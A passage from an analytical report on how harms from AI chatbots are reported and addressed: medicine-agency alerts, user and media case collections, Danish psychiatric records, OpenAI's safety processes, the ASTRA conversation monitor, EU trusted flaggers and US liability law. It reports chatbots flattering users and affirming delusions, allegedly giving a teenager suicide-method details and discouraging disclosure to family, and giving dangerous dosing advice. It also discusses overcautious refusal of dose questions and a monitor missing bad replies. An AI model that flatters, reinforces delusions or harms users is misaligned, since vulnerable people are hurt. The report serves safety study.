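ANSM, the French medicines agency, warned the public in November that an AI's advice about medicines can be dangerous (ANSM's *Médicaments et traitements*). Nationally, it counted eight medication incidents after people consulted an AI between 2024 and 2026, one of which led to a hospital stay, according to What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026). Jonniaux's *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA* (2026) reports that the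 incidents included paracetamol overdoses and people taking too much migraine medicine, and that the true number could be much higher. The eight may include some of the five centres' cases, so adding the two totals could count some cases twice.

Eight is a tiny number for a country of 68 million people. If 94% of these incidents in France went unreported, the median rate for drug reactions generally, the real total would be about 130. Even that would probably be too low, because patients and doctors can report an overdose without mentioning the chatbot. But people do sometimes mention it, even with no special form to prompt them.

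A drug safety system can catch chatbot harm only when a medicine is involved. An overdose fits well because the reporter can name the drug, the dose and the reaction. The man with bromide poisoning would have been outside the system's normal scope because he was using a chemical as table salt. A delusion encouraged by a chatbot would also be outside it if the person took no drug. Stopping a medicine on a chatbot's advice is a borderline case because the reporter has to name a suspected product. If someone's epilepsy returns after they stop taking lamotrigine, lamotrigine doesn't fit that description well, since the problem began when they stopped the drug.

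Loupia (2026) reports in *L'ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l'IA pour doser les médicaments* that the agency responded by asking patients to check every chatbot answer against the medicine's leaflet or with a health professional. That is good advice, but it doesn't change the chatbots.

### What users, families and newspapers describe

For harms that involve no medicine, much of the evidence comes from the Human Line Project, the support group that collects people's stories. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed reports submitted through its online form between August 2025 and early February 2026. After they removed duplicates and reports with too little detail, 185 remained, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew them. Most of the researchers were at King's College London or a London mental health trust, and one runs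 the Human Line Project. Two declare unrelated research funding from OpenAI.

The 90 were mostly close relatives (40) and partners (27). Nine had some other connection, so almost all of the 185 reports came from users, their families and their friends, and very few can have come from professionals. Yet 55 of the reports mention that the person had seen a health professional, and 39 mention a hospital admission.

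Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the 185 reports (55%) described delusions. More than half of these involved grandiose beliefs, and about a third involved persecution. The researchers suggest that grandiosity may be more common because chatbots flatter their users. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had apparently agreed with the beliefs. Across all 185 reports, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship and 31 a lost job, and four described a suicide.

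None of these cases is clinically confirmed, because the researchers could not verify diagnoses. The raters had only short descriptions, and they agreed about delusions in 71% of the reports before a third rater settled their disagreements. They found it even harder to agree on whether someone was mentally ill for the first time, so the finding that this was suspected in 45% of cases is shaky.

The form's questions also shaped the answers. The most common theme in reports with delusions was a belief that the AI was conscious, but the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had said this. That form had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the overall figure of 32% with a previous mental illness is misleadingly low. Among people who reported for themselves, the figure was 55%.

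The difference between the two groups supports the case for letting families report. Loss of insight, meaning that people don't realise they are ill, appeared in 60% of the accounts from relatives and friends but only 22% of the users' own. For isolation, the figures were 84% and 31%. Morrin and colleagues note that people in a delusional episode may not recognise it, but also that relatives may report the more severe cases. The two groups were also asked different questions, which probably explains some of the gap.

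In the 86 reports that gave a date, harm began mostly between April and September 2025. That timing could point to a product fault, because in April OpenAI released its excessively flattering update to GPT-4o and ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on a user's earlier chats. But the Human Line Project's form opened in August 2025, and people who find a new form tend to report something recent. More people were also using chatbots by then. The form for relatives asked which platform the person had used but not which model, so its responses can't show whether the update was to blame.

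Newspaper reports are grimmer. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched mainly Google News and found 71 articles in English and French, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation.

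The review's abstract mistakenly describes those 35 suicides as 57% of "cases". That percentage is out of 61, but there were only 36 cases, so the 61 must be articles. A death that ten newspapers covered would therefore count ten times. The same problem affects the finding that 19 of 21 outcomes among minors were fatal. Elsewhere the review says clearly that it counts media reports and doesn't verify the events behind them.

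Much of the newspaper coverage stems from lawsuits. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Lawsuits also give journalists documents to work from, and 34 of 61 articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots. Journalists therefore often have a record of the conversation, which the doctors in the bromide case lacked, although a family's lawyer will naturally choose the most damaging pages. They rarely have medical evidence, and only one of the 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical records. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any other explanation for what happened.

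The newspapers and the support group may not be independent sources. They cover nearly the same months, and a family that sues or talks to a reporter may well fill in the group's form too. Some of the four suicides could be among the deaths reported in the press.

Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), an earlier collection, covers a wider range of harms, including sexual harassment by companion chatbots, encouragement of violence, and chatbots that coach teenagers in starvation diets. It draws on news and academic reports from November 2024 to July 2025 and describes itself as anecdotal. It also mixes real harm with tests, such as one in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy. The tests show what a chatbot can say, but nobody was hurt in them. Only two of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project mentioned an eating disorder. Such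 harm may be rare, or the people affected may not contact a group best known for its work on delusions.

### What clinicians write in their notes

Researchers in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of about 54,000 patients (The Medical Republic, *Paranoid?*) for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings such as "ChatGBT" (PsyPost, *AI and mental health*). This method doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed any disagreements, and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. The notes also described 20 patients whom chatbots had helped with practical tasks, which a register of harms would not include.

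This approach removes the weakest step in the reporting chain. In the invented example of 1,000 harmed users, professionals recognised 60 cases but reported only four. A search could have found most of the 60 if the professionals had written them down. The approach also uses existing patient records, as Reiter recommended.

Chatbot use still gets into the notes only if the patient mentions it and the clinician thinks it worth writing down. If only one in ten of the 54,000 patients had ever used a chatbot, that would be 5,400 people. The notes mention 126, or about 2% of that number.

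Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study shows only the "tip of the iceberg". Descriptions of harm in the notes increased over time, but he thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the increase.

The Danish patients were already in psychiatric care, so clinicians had assessed their illnesses, which is an advantage over the online form. But because they were already patients, the study can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill. The search terms would also miss a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika by name, and a note such as "ChatGPT agrees with his theory" doesn't include any of what ChatGPT wrote.

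### Which harms, how severe and how certain

The table sets the main collections side by side.

| Source | Cases | Who described the harm | Main harms | Main gap in the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eichenberger and colleagues | 1 | Hospital doctors | Bromide poisoning with psychosis | No conversation log |
| ANSM | 8 | People who report drug reactions | Medication errors, including overdoses; one hospital stay | Only harms that involve a medicine |
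| Morrin and colleagues | 185 | Users, relatives and friends | Delusions and isolation; four suicides | No verified diagnoses |
| Chung and colleagues | 36, in 71 articles | Journalists | Suicide and psychiatric hospitalisation | Hardly any medical or police records |
| Danish records, as described by PsyPost | 38 | Psychiatric staff | Worsened delusions, among others | Only what staff wrote down |

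Each source mostly contains the harms that its contributors are likely to come across. Drug safety centres hear about overdoses, and newspapers hear about deaths and lawsuits. Delusions are prominent in both the Danish notes and the Human Line Project's reports. This agreement is stronger evidence than the overlap with the press, because psychiatric staff in Denmark and mostly North American users and families wrote their accounts separately. Still, psychiatric patients are more likely than other people to have delusions, whether or not they use a chatbot.

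The sources differ most on severity. Death was the outcome in 40 of the 61 newspaper articles that the reviewers could grade (about two-thirds), but in four of 185 Human Line Project reports (about 2%). Neither figure represents harmed users in general, because newspapers seldom cover someone who lost a few weeks' sleep, and someone who felt slightly worse after talking to a chatbot wouldn't look for a support group.

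The bromide case has the strongest evidence of cause, because a toxic substance links the man's diet to his illness. The French overdoses are probably similar. A doctor can often establish that too much paracetamol caused the damage, but usually has only the patient's word that a chatbot suggested the dose.

With delusions, it is uncertain even whether heavy chatbot use causes the symptoms or results from them. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and has more ideas, and may spend all night talking to ChatGPT as a result. A full log with dates could help show whether the strange beliefs came before the heavy use, and whether the user or the chatbot raised them first. But *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients who admit to using a chatbot still don't disclose what they told it. In those cases, the clinicians who could best interpret the log don't see it.

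### Why there is still no rate

None of these collections gives a rate of harm. With 185 reports from hundreds of millions of users, harm could be extremely rare, or it could be fairly common and almost never reported.

The Danish study comes closest to giving a rate of harm, because it has a known number of patients. Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about seven in 10,000, but this isn't the risk of using a chatbot. The figure is too low because the 54,000 include patients who never used one, and the 38 leave out any harm that staff didn't hear about or record. Some of the 38 may also have got worse for unrelated reasons, which would make the figure too high.

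The figures can't be used to rank the products either. ChatGPT accounts for 68% of the Human Line Project's reports and 72% of the newspaper articles, but Morrin and colleagues think this may simply reflect its popularity. All ten articles about Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, involved minors. That could reflect who uses the service or which families sued.

Trials could supply a rate more easily, since the researchers know exactly who used the chatbot. But *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health and found little systematic monitoring of adverse events. Some studies recorded failures, including chatbots that missed suicidal thoughts. A rate from such trials wouldn't apply directly to ChatGPT, which people use for longer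 and with less supervision, but it would be a starting point.

The wider literature is large, but most of it is about other questions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included 119 articles. Many discuss possible risks, test chatbots on invented patients, or look for correlations between dependence on chatbots and mental health symptoms. Tests on invented patients can show that a chatbot answers badly, but not how many real people ask it the same question.

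### Little from schools and libraries

None of these collections visibly draws on teachers or librarians, and there doesn't seem to be a well-known collection from schools or libraries. The closest equivalents are the Library of Virginia's estimate of how many emailed questions come from ChatGPT and the Library Freedom Project's survey of staff. These describe librarians' workload and impressions, not individual cases of harm.

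The gap matters most for children. Only 13 of the Human Line Project's 185 reports concerned someone under 18, and 12 of those came from the young people themselves and one from somebody who knew the child. By contrast, 21 of the 71 newspaper articles were about minors, and nearly all of those described a death. So the evidence about children is largely lawsuits over suicides and a dozen accounts from teenagers who found the form on their own, with almost nothing about the slower changes a teacher might notice.

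## How developers use reports from outside

If the pharmacist's report about warfarin and ibuprofen reaches the chatbot's developer, staff there have to pick it out from complaints about billing and slow replies. They then have to check whether the chatbot still gives that advice and whether other users got it, change the chatbot, test the change and tell the pharmacist. OpenAI has published a fair amount about how it changes and tests ChatGPT, but much less about how it handles incoming complaints.

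### From a complaint to a change

In October 2025, OpenAI described how it improves ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Staff map the types of harm, then measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health experts review the definitions and policies. The company then retrains the model or changes the product, and measures again. A pharmacist's letter could influence the first two steps, but the process has no separate step for complaints.

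The table shows what happens to the warfarin report inside a company. The last column draws on that account and on OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

| Step | What the warfarin report would need | What the two accounts describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | A reader who sees that it concerns safety and passes it to the right team | Nothing |
| Reproducing the behaviour | The conversation, model version and saved memories, then many attempts at the same question | Tests on difficult example conversations, but not how staff re-create a reported one |
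| Finding a pattern | A search for other people on blood thinners who got the same advice | Software that looks for possible errors across real conversations |
| Changing the product | Retraining, new rules for the model, or a different model for such questions | Several kinds of change, with examples |
| Testing | The same question and similar ones, before and after the change | Methods and results |
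| Telling the reporter | A message that explains what the company found | Nothing |

Besides retraining its models to handle distress, OpenAI rewrote parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests for future models. These tests may matter most in the long run, because a fault that nobody tests for can come back with the next release. If a developer added the warfarin question to its standard tests, the pharmacist's one report could protect people for years.

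Some feedback from outside can make a chatbot worse. OpenAI later said that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which probably weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test scores and a trial with users looked good. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, and people often like being agreed with. A pharmacist's report about nosebleeds is much rarer than a rating and contains information that ratings don't.

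### What companies are known to have done

Outsiders mostly learn about a company's response from the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry. A language model extracted the responses reported in the articles and classified 6,893 entries.

The classification has eight categories and 32 subcategories. Four categories come from an earlier MIT scheme: governance, technical controls, operational processes, and transparency. The researchers added four more for product restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance or denial. An entry could have up to five labels.

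Investigations were the most common subcategory overall, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified entries, depending on the collection. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45%, and restrictions on a product in 20% to 25%. Only 3% to 4% included avoidance or denial, which is probably too low, since a company that ignores a complaint rarely makes the news.

These figures can't show how often a report from outside leads to a fix. Most importantly, the researchers recorded promises as well as completed actions and did not check whether anything worked. Journalists hear about lawsuits more easily than about retraining, so the figures probably overstate the role of courts. They cover all kinds of AI, and an incident that appears in two collections counts twice. The software found no response in 2,803 entries, but some of those articles didn't describe an AI incident, so 2,803 is not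 the number of companies that did nothing.

Their case study of harmful chatbot replies to vulnerable users shows the difference between promises and results. Two of its three entries concern a 16-year-old who died. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. In the third, a campaign group's testers posed as vulnerable teenagers, and ChatGPT gave them detailed instructions on matters such as drug use and eating disorders.

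Popchanovska and colleagues mark the longer-term changes in this case as "Announced only". OpenAI had said it was working to make emergency services easier to reach, connect users with trusted contacts and strengthen protections for teenagers. It also said it would keep improving its models, which had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependence.

OpenAI has since kept some of these promises by releasing products, including Trusted Contact and the teenage version of ChatGPT. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found the alerts to parents unreliable, and there is still no independent evidence that the protections for teenagers work reliably. For delusions and dependence, the main evidence of improvement is OpenAI's own measurements.

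Outsiders also can't easily tell what prompted a change. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks and help them think through personal problems instead of answering directly, but according to the article about the campaign group's tests, this was a response to wider criticism. In another case, ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. ChatGPT can now search current news articles, which may make such errors less likely, but OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to add search. A professional who reports a fault and later sees it disappear can't assume that the report helped.

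### Clinicians who work with the developer

OpenAI also gets advice from clinicians it recruits. By October 2025, its Global Physician Network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 helped with the work on distress. They wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated their safety, or advised on the general approach. A separate Expert Council on Well-Being and AI advises OpenAI on what healthy use should look like.

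The table compares the three ways OpenAI measured the results. A "problem reply" is one that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

| Subject of the conversation | Problem replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August 2025 | Problem replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Replies that passed automated tests, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% |
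| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' judgements are the most convincing of the three measures because people with relevant training read more than 1,800 replies. They also show the smallest improvement, a 39% reduction that leaves 61 of every 100 problem replies in place. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measures compared it with an earlier GPT-5, so the results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations for the automated tests, so the earlier GPT-5's 27% result doesn't mean that most ordinary conversations went badly.

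The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings. Two people who rated replies good or bad by coin toss would agree half the time, so the clinicians' agreement was better than chance but limited. A developer therefore can't settle every dispute about a reply by asking one more psychiatrist.

By June 2026, the network's physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies about health, and OpenAI had turned their comments into criteria for its tests. In one comparison, physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant above those that other physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access. This result is strong evidence that the model can write good answers to the questions in the test.

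Unlike people who send in scattered reports, these clinicians can agree on a standard, apply it to thousands of replies, and find a dangerous answer before any patient sees it. OpenAI can ask a specialist whether a model mishandles warfarin, and it would be foolish to wait for pharmacists to report the problem instead.

A reviewer normally sees a reply but not what the user does next. In the bromide case, a reviewer who saw only a general question about replacing chloride might have marked the answer down slightly for lacking context, without knowing that the user would eat the substitute. A panel is also unlikely to test for a misunderstanding that nobody has thought of, and real users constantly have such misunderstandings.

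The developer also chooses the clinicians, the replies they review and the results it publishes. The clinicians may do excellent work, but an outside pharmacist can raise a subject the company didn't ask about.

### Could the developer do it all by monitoring?

The best argument against relying on intermediaries is that the developer's software can check far more conversations than intermediaries will hear about. In the hypothetical example above, 1,000 harmed users produced about four professional reports. Software can check a conversation even if the user never visits a doctor, mentions the chatbot or remembers which version it was. It can also detect a new fault within hours, whereas a pharmacist may take months to see a second case.

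OpenAI already monitors real health conversations for possible factual errors, using software it describes as privacy-preserving. In June 2026, it reported that the share of replies with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, and the software can't count errors it doesn't recognise. Still, ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, and no network of professionals could produce a comparable figure.

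*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) is a validation study of ASTRA, a system that checks whole conversations between users and AI therapy tools. Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 imaginary conversations, about half short and half long. Some contained obvious dangers, some subtle ones and some none. ASTRA, which runs on an OpenAI model, looked for four kinds of risk from the user and four from the AI. The researchers compared its answers with those of human raters.

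ASTRA found every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. This is impressive because about half of the risky behaviour was meant to be subtle, such as calling life pointless. But ASTRA missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the AI encouraged self-harm or otherwise responded badly to it, and about a third of those in which the AI was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate.

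ASTRA was therefore better at finding users in danger than at finding the chatbot's faults, which a developer needs to know about to correct them. This is easy to overlook because the headline result was at least 90% accuracy in every category. Accuracy was 94% for bad responses to self-harm, but software that never flagged anything would have scored about 77%, because most of the conversations contained no such response.

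There were no false alarms, but with so few conversations, the true false alarm rate for self-harm could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, and with suicidal planning as rare as OpenAI estimates, only about 3% of alerts would be right. The longest conversations were meant to be around 60 turns, far shorter than years of daily use like Bowen Wan's. Szoke and colleagues say their results don't show ASTRA is ready for real use.

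Better models will probably reduce these errors, so the case for intermediaries shouldn't depend on software continuing to miss a quarter of bad replies. But even perfect software can read only what is in the log. Users sometimes tell a chatbot what happened next, but if someone stops writing, the log looks the same whether they recovered, switched to Gemini or went into hospital. The pharmacist knows about the nosebleeds and the antibiotic, and a teacher may know that a pupil who told a chatbot she was fine has stopped eating lunch.

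### Joining the log to what happened next

The pharmacist's medical facts and the developer's records would be much more useful together. The customer in the warfarin case could select the conversation in the app and get a code for it. The pharmacist would send the medical facts to an independent register under that code, and the developer would send the register the conversation, the model version and any relevant saved memories. An analyst could then see both the advice and what happened afterwards, and ask the developer how many other people on warfarin had received similar advice.

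This would need two permissions from the customer, one for the pharmacist to share his health information and one for the developer to release the conversation. He should be able to give either without the other. Before he agrees, he needs to know which conversations the register will receive, how long it will keep them, who will read them and whether the developer may train models on them. He should also know that the developer can link the code to his account, so any medical facts the register passes back could become part of what the company knows about him.

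Consent will be hardest to get in some of the most important cases. A patient with delusions about his chatbot may see the request as part of a plot, or may be too ill to decide. His psychiatrist could ask again after he recovers, if the log still exists. A teenager may need a parent's permission, depending on her age and country, and asking for it could reveal what she wanted to keep private. When someone refuses, the professional should still be able to report the harm without the conversation.

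Even a few joined reports could show a developer how much its monitoring misses, a check it lacks if it relies on monitoring alone. Suppose the software flags 600 conversations that reviewers confirm were harmful. Professionals separately report 50 harmful conversations, and the software had flagged 30 of them, or 60%. If it catches the same share of all harmful conversations, there were about 1,000 in total, and it missed about 400. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true total would probably be higher, because software and professionals both find obvious cases more easily.

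### Trusted flaggers in the EU

Developers might read professionals' reports sooner if they knew which reporters to trust. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, similarly gives organisations with expertise in illegal content the status of trusted flagger, and platforms must deal with their reports before those of ordinary users.

An organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the digital services regulator in its own EU country. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the organisation must show that it is expert at finding and reporting illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works carefully, accurately and objectively. The status then applies throughout the EU. Flaggers must publish a yearly report on what they flagged and what the platforms did about it. A regulator can withdraw the status.

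In return, platforms must decide on these reports "without undue delay", according to *Trusted flaggers*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. The platform still decides whether the content is illegal and whether to remove it.

More than 70 organisations had trusted flagger status by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). They include children's helplines in Austria, Italy and Lithuania. The Italian helpline, Telefono Azzurro, covers incitement to self-harm. So some organisations that listen to distressed children already have a priority route to online platforms.

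The early results are mixed. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers, about 15% of those accredited at the time. Trusted flagger status could get platforms to act faster, but it brought more work and no extra money, and each platform had its own reporting channels and priorities. One organisation spent more than 200 hours on its application. The interviews can't show how many reports led to removals, and the researchers didn't speak to platforms or regulators.

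The priority rule for trusted flaggers doesn't appear to clearly cover any chatbot. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act on 31 August 2026, but as a very large online search engine, and the priority rule applies to online platforms. A flagger could report illegal ChatGPT output posted on Reddit, but OpenAI doesn't seem to owe the flagger the same priority for output inside ChatGPT. Bad advice about warfarin would probably fall outside the rule anyway, because it is dangerous but not usually illegal.

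The designation may also help by requiring OpenAI to assess and reduce serious risks from the service by January 2027, including risks to children and to users' mental and physical well-being. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the Act lists cooperation with trusted flaggers as one way to reduce such risks. OpenAI could therefore choose to offer it. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is still unclear how far the duties extend beyond search to ordinary chat, which is how most people use ChatGPT.

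They also point out that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks. Researchers might use this right to find out how many people asked ChatGPT about stopping a medicine. Reports of harm lack this number, which is needed to estimate how often such conversations lead to harm. Whether researchers can get it depends partly on how the Commission treats ordinary chat.

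Developers can give trusted reporters priority without a law requiring it. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a Commission study that found 47 voluntary flagger schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. These schemes often chose members by reputation, and a developer that did the same could easily favour organisations it finds agreeable. It would be better for an independent body to choose the members and for the developer to publish how many of their reports it accepted.

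For chatbots, the flagger should probably be an organisation such as a poison centre, a children's helpline or a national pharmacists' association. Few pharmacists would spend 200 hours on an application, but an association could apply once, collect reports from its members, remove duplicates and send the developer the cases that seem to form a pattern. Teachers' and librarians' associations could do the same. The developer would need to accept reports of harm as well as illegality, and to tell the association what it found.

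Priority can also give a reporter too much influence. Critics worry that platforms will remove lawful content to satisfy trusted flaggers. A chatbot developer might respond to a report from a pharmacists' association by making its model refuse every question about doses, which would reduce reports but leave many people without useful information. A developer that changes its model after such a report should therefore test whether the model has stopped giving the dangerous answer and whether it still answers safe questions.

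## Who carries the duty, the cost and the blame

A pharmacist who asks customers about chatbots and reports what she hears does extra work, usually for no extra pay, and may take on some legal risk. The developer gets free safety information, and would gain even more if courts came to hold her responsible for catching the chatbot's mistakes. American drug companies already benefit from a roughly similar rule, the learned intermediary doctrine.

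### Could a developer rely on someone's doctor?

Under the doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctors who prescribe it. If the maker warns doctors that a drug can damage the liver and one of them doesn't tell a patient who is then injured, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice but will probably lose a failure-to-warn claim against the maker. Bexis (2026), who blogs about drug and device law, finds support for the rule in every state, including 37 where the highest court or a statute has adopted it.

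*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* gives two reasons for the rule. Doctors have the training to turn a general warning into advice for one person, and when the rule developed, companies had no practical way to warn each patient directly. Bexis adds a third reason, protecting the relationship between doctor and patient.

These reasons are weaker when a company deals with patients directly. In 1999, the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let a company that had advertised its contraceptive implant to women rely on the doctrine. Few other courts have followed New Jersey. An older exception covers mass vaccination, where no doctor weighs the risks for each person, so the maker has to make sure the people being vaccinated are warned.

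How the doctrine applies to AI depends on whether a clinician stands between the software and the patient. If a hospital builds an AI tool into its record system and a doctor reviews the advice, Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may still shield the developer. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* is more doubtful, because a language model can produce fluent but invented evidence that a busy doctor is less able to detect than the developer. When a chatbot advises patients directly, Etkin and Joralemon say the reason to shield the developer disappears. Courts have consistently held that a manufacturer owes its duty to the patient when there is no learned intermediary.

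A developer could still try the argument in a case like Bowen Wan's. It might say that she had a specialist who already knew the dangers of stopping lamotrigine, and that the company never meant its chatbot to replace him. Her family could answer that he had been warned about lamotrigine but not that ChatGPT might write a tapering schedule, and that he hadn't chosen ChatGPT for her and couldn't see what it told her. The family's argument is much stronger. Even if the developer won on this point, a claim that the chatbot was badly designed could continue, because the doctrine mainly concerns warnings.

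A formal oversight role for pharmacists might make the developer's argument look a little stronger. A developer could send pharmacists a monthly bulletin of known faults and later claim it had warned the intermediaries. That should fail because pharmacists don't decide who uses a chatbot, but a law that set up a reporting scheme could rule out the claim in one sentence.

Pharmacists also have to consider their own liability. Reed Smith's *One headcount to learned intermediary rule them all*, a law firm's survey of the states, quotes Alabama decisions under which a pharmacist who fills a valid prescription generally has no duty to warn the customer about side effects. Some other courts have imposed a narrow duty when the pharmacy already knows of a specific danger. In 2002, for example, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy should have warned a customer or her doctor when its records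 showed that a drug was unsafe for someone with her allergy. A pharmacist who hears about a chatbot's tapering plan also knows of a specific danger, so if she worries mostly about being sued, she may decide it's safer not to ask about such plans.

Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law could come to require doctors to ask patients about chatbot advice, because malpractice depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Hospital accreditation standards already require clinicians to find out everything a patient is taking, but they don't fully cover drugs that the patient has stopped on a chatbot's advice or is thinking of starting. Etkin and Joralemon recommend asking one question at intake and recording how the doctor dealt with the answer. This is good practice even if their prediction about the courts is wrong.

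### Laws that make a professional the gatekeeper

Some US states have gone further and legally require a professional between AI and the patient. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, enacted in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, including therapy through AI. A therapist may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and preparing notes, but keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". The therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions, or produce unreviewed treatment plans. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each.

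*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as joining Illinois and Nevada. Their laws vary a lot. Tennessee's, for example, only bars developers from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI in Mental Health*, found 143 state bills introduced between January 2022 and May 2025 that could affect AI in mental health. Of these, 49 (34%) explicitly required a human to monitor, approve or participate in an essential part of the service. Only six of the 143 (4%) required oversight by a licensed mental health professional. States had enacted 20 of the 143 bills by May 2025.

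These laws do little about the chatbot on a patient's phone. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) points out that where a state regulates only clinicians' use of AI, a patient can leave the appointment and open an unregulated chatbot. The Illinois Act does ban companies from offering AI therapy, but it exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. A developer that never uses the word "therapy" can therefore at least argue that its chatbot is allowed.

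The professionals are easier to regulate. Aldhalimi notes that a clinic may choose record software that contains AI, and its therapists are responsible for how they use it even though they may not know the AI is there. Illinois also excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so if a psychologist and a psychiatrist used the same tool with the same patient, only the psychologist would risk a penalty under the Act.

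### The clozapine programme

A mandatory gate can do harm even when the danger is real and the gatekeepers are competent, as the case of clozapine shows. Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other treatment. It can also cause a severe shortage of certain white blood cells, which leaves patients open to fatal infections. Soon after it went on sale in Finland in the 1970s, eight patients died.

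When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required patients to have blood tests. From 2015, a single national programme required doctors and pharmacies to obtain certification and register each patient. Before handing over the tablets, the pharmacist had to check that the patient had an acceptable blood count on file.

The FDA ended the programme on 13 June 2025 (FDA, 2025). Its review had found that doctors understood the risk much better than in 1989, and it concluded that the warnings on the label were enough. It also expected this to improve access to the drug and reduce work for the health system. According to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*, the agency's outside advisers had voted 14 to 1 to end the programme after hearing from patients and clinicians about delays that led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and some suicide attempts.

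*Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 196 physicians who prescribed the drug. About two-thirds thought the benefits of the programme's certification and blood tests outweighed the drawbacks, but 60% said the testing requirement often delayed treatment. The survey left out doctors who had been put off prescribing clozapine altogether, and they probably had a lower opinion of the programme.

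Prescribing has increased modestly since then. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) followed about 200,000 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New prescriptions rose from an average of about 10 per 10,000 patients a month to about 15, and the share of patients on clozapine rose from 6% to 7%. The rise was gradual and may have had other causes. Between 20% and 30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from the drug, so the paperwork was not the only obstacle.

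The FDA no longer requires a blood test result before a pharmacist dispenses clozapine, but it still recommends the tests and asks doctors and patients to report side effects. That seems a reasonable model for chatbots too, especially since a mandatory check would be much weaker for them. A pharmacist could withhold clozapine until the result arrived, but nobody can withhold a free app that way, and a user blocked from one chatbot can open another.

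### Blame without control

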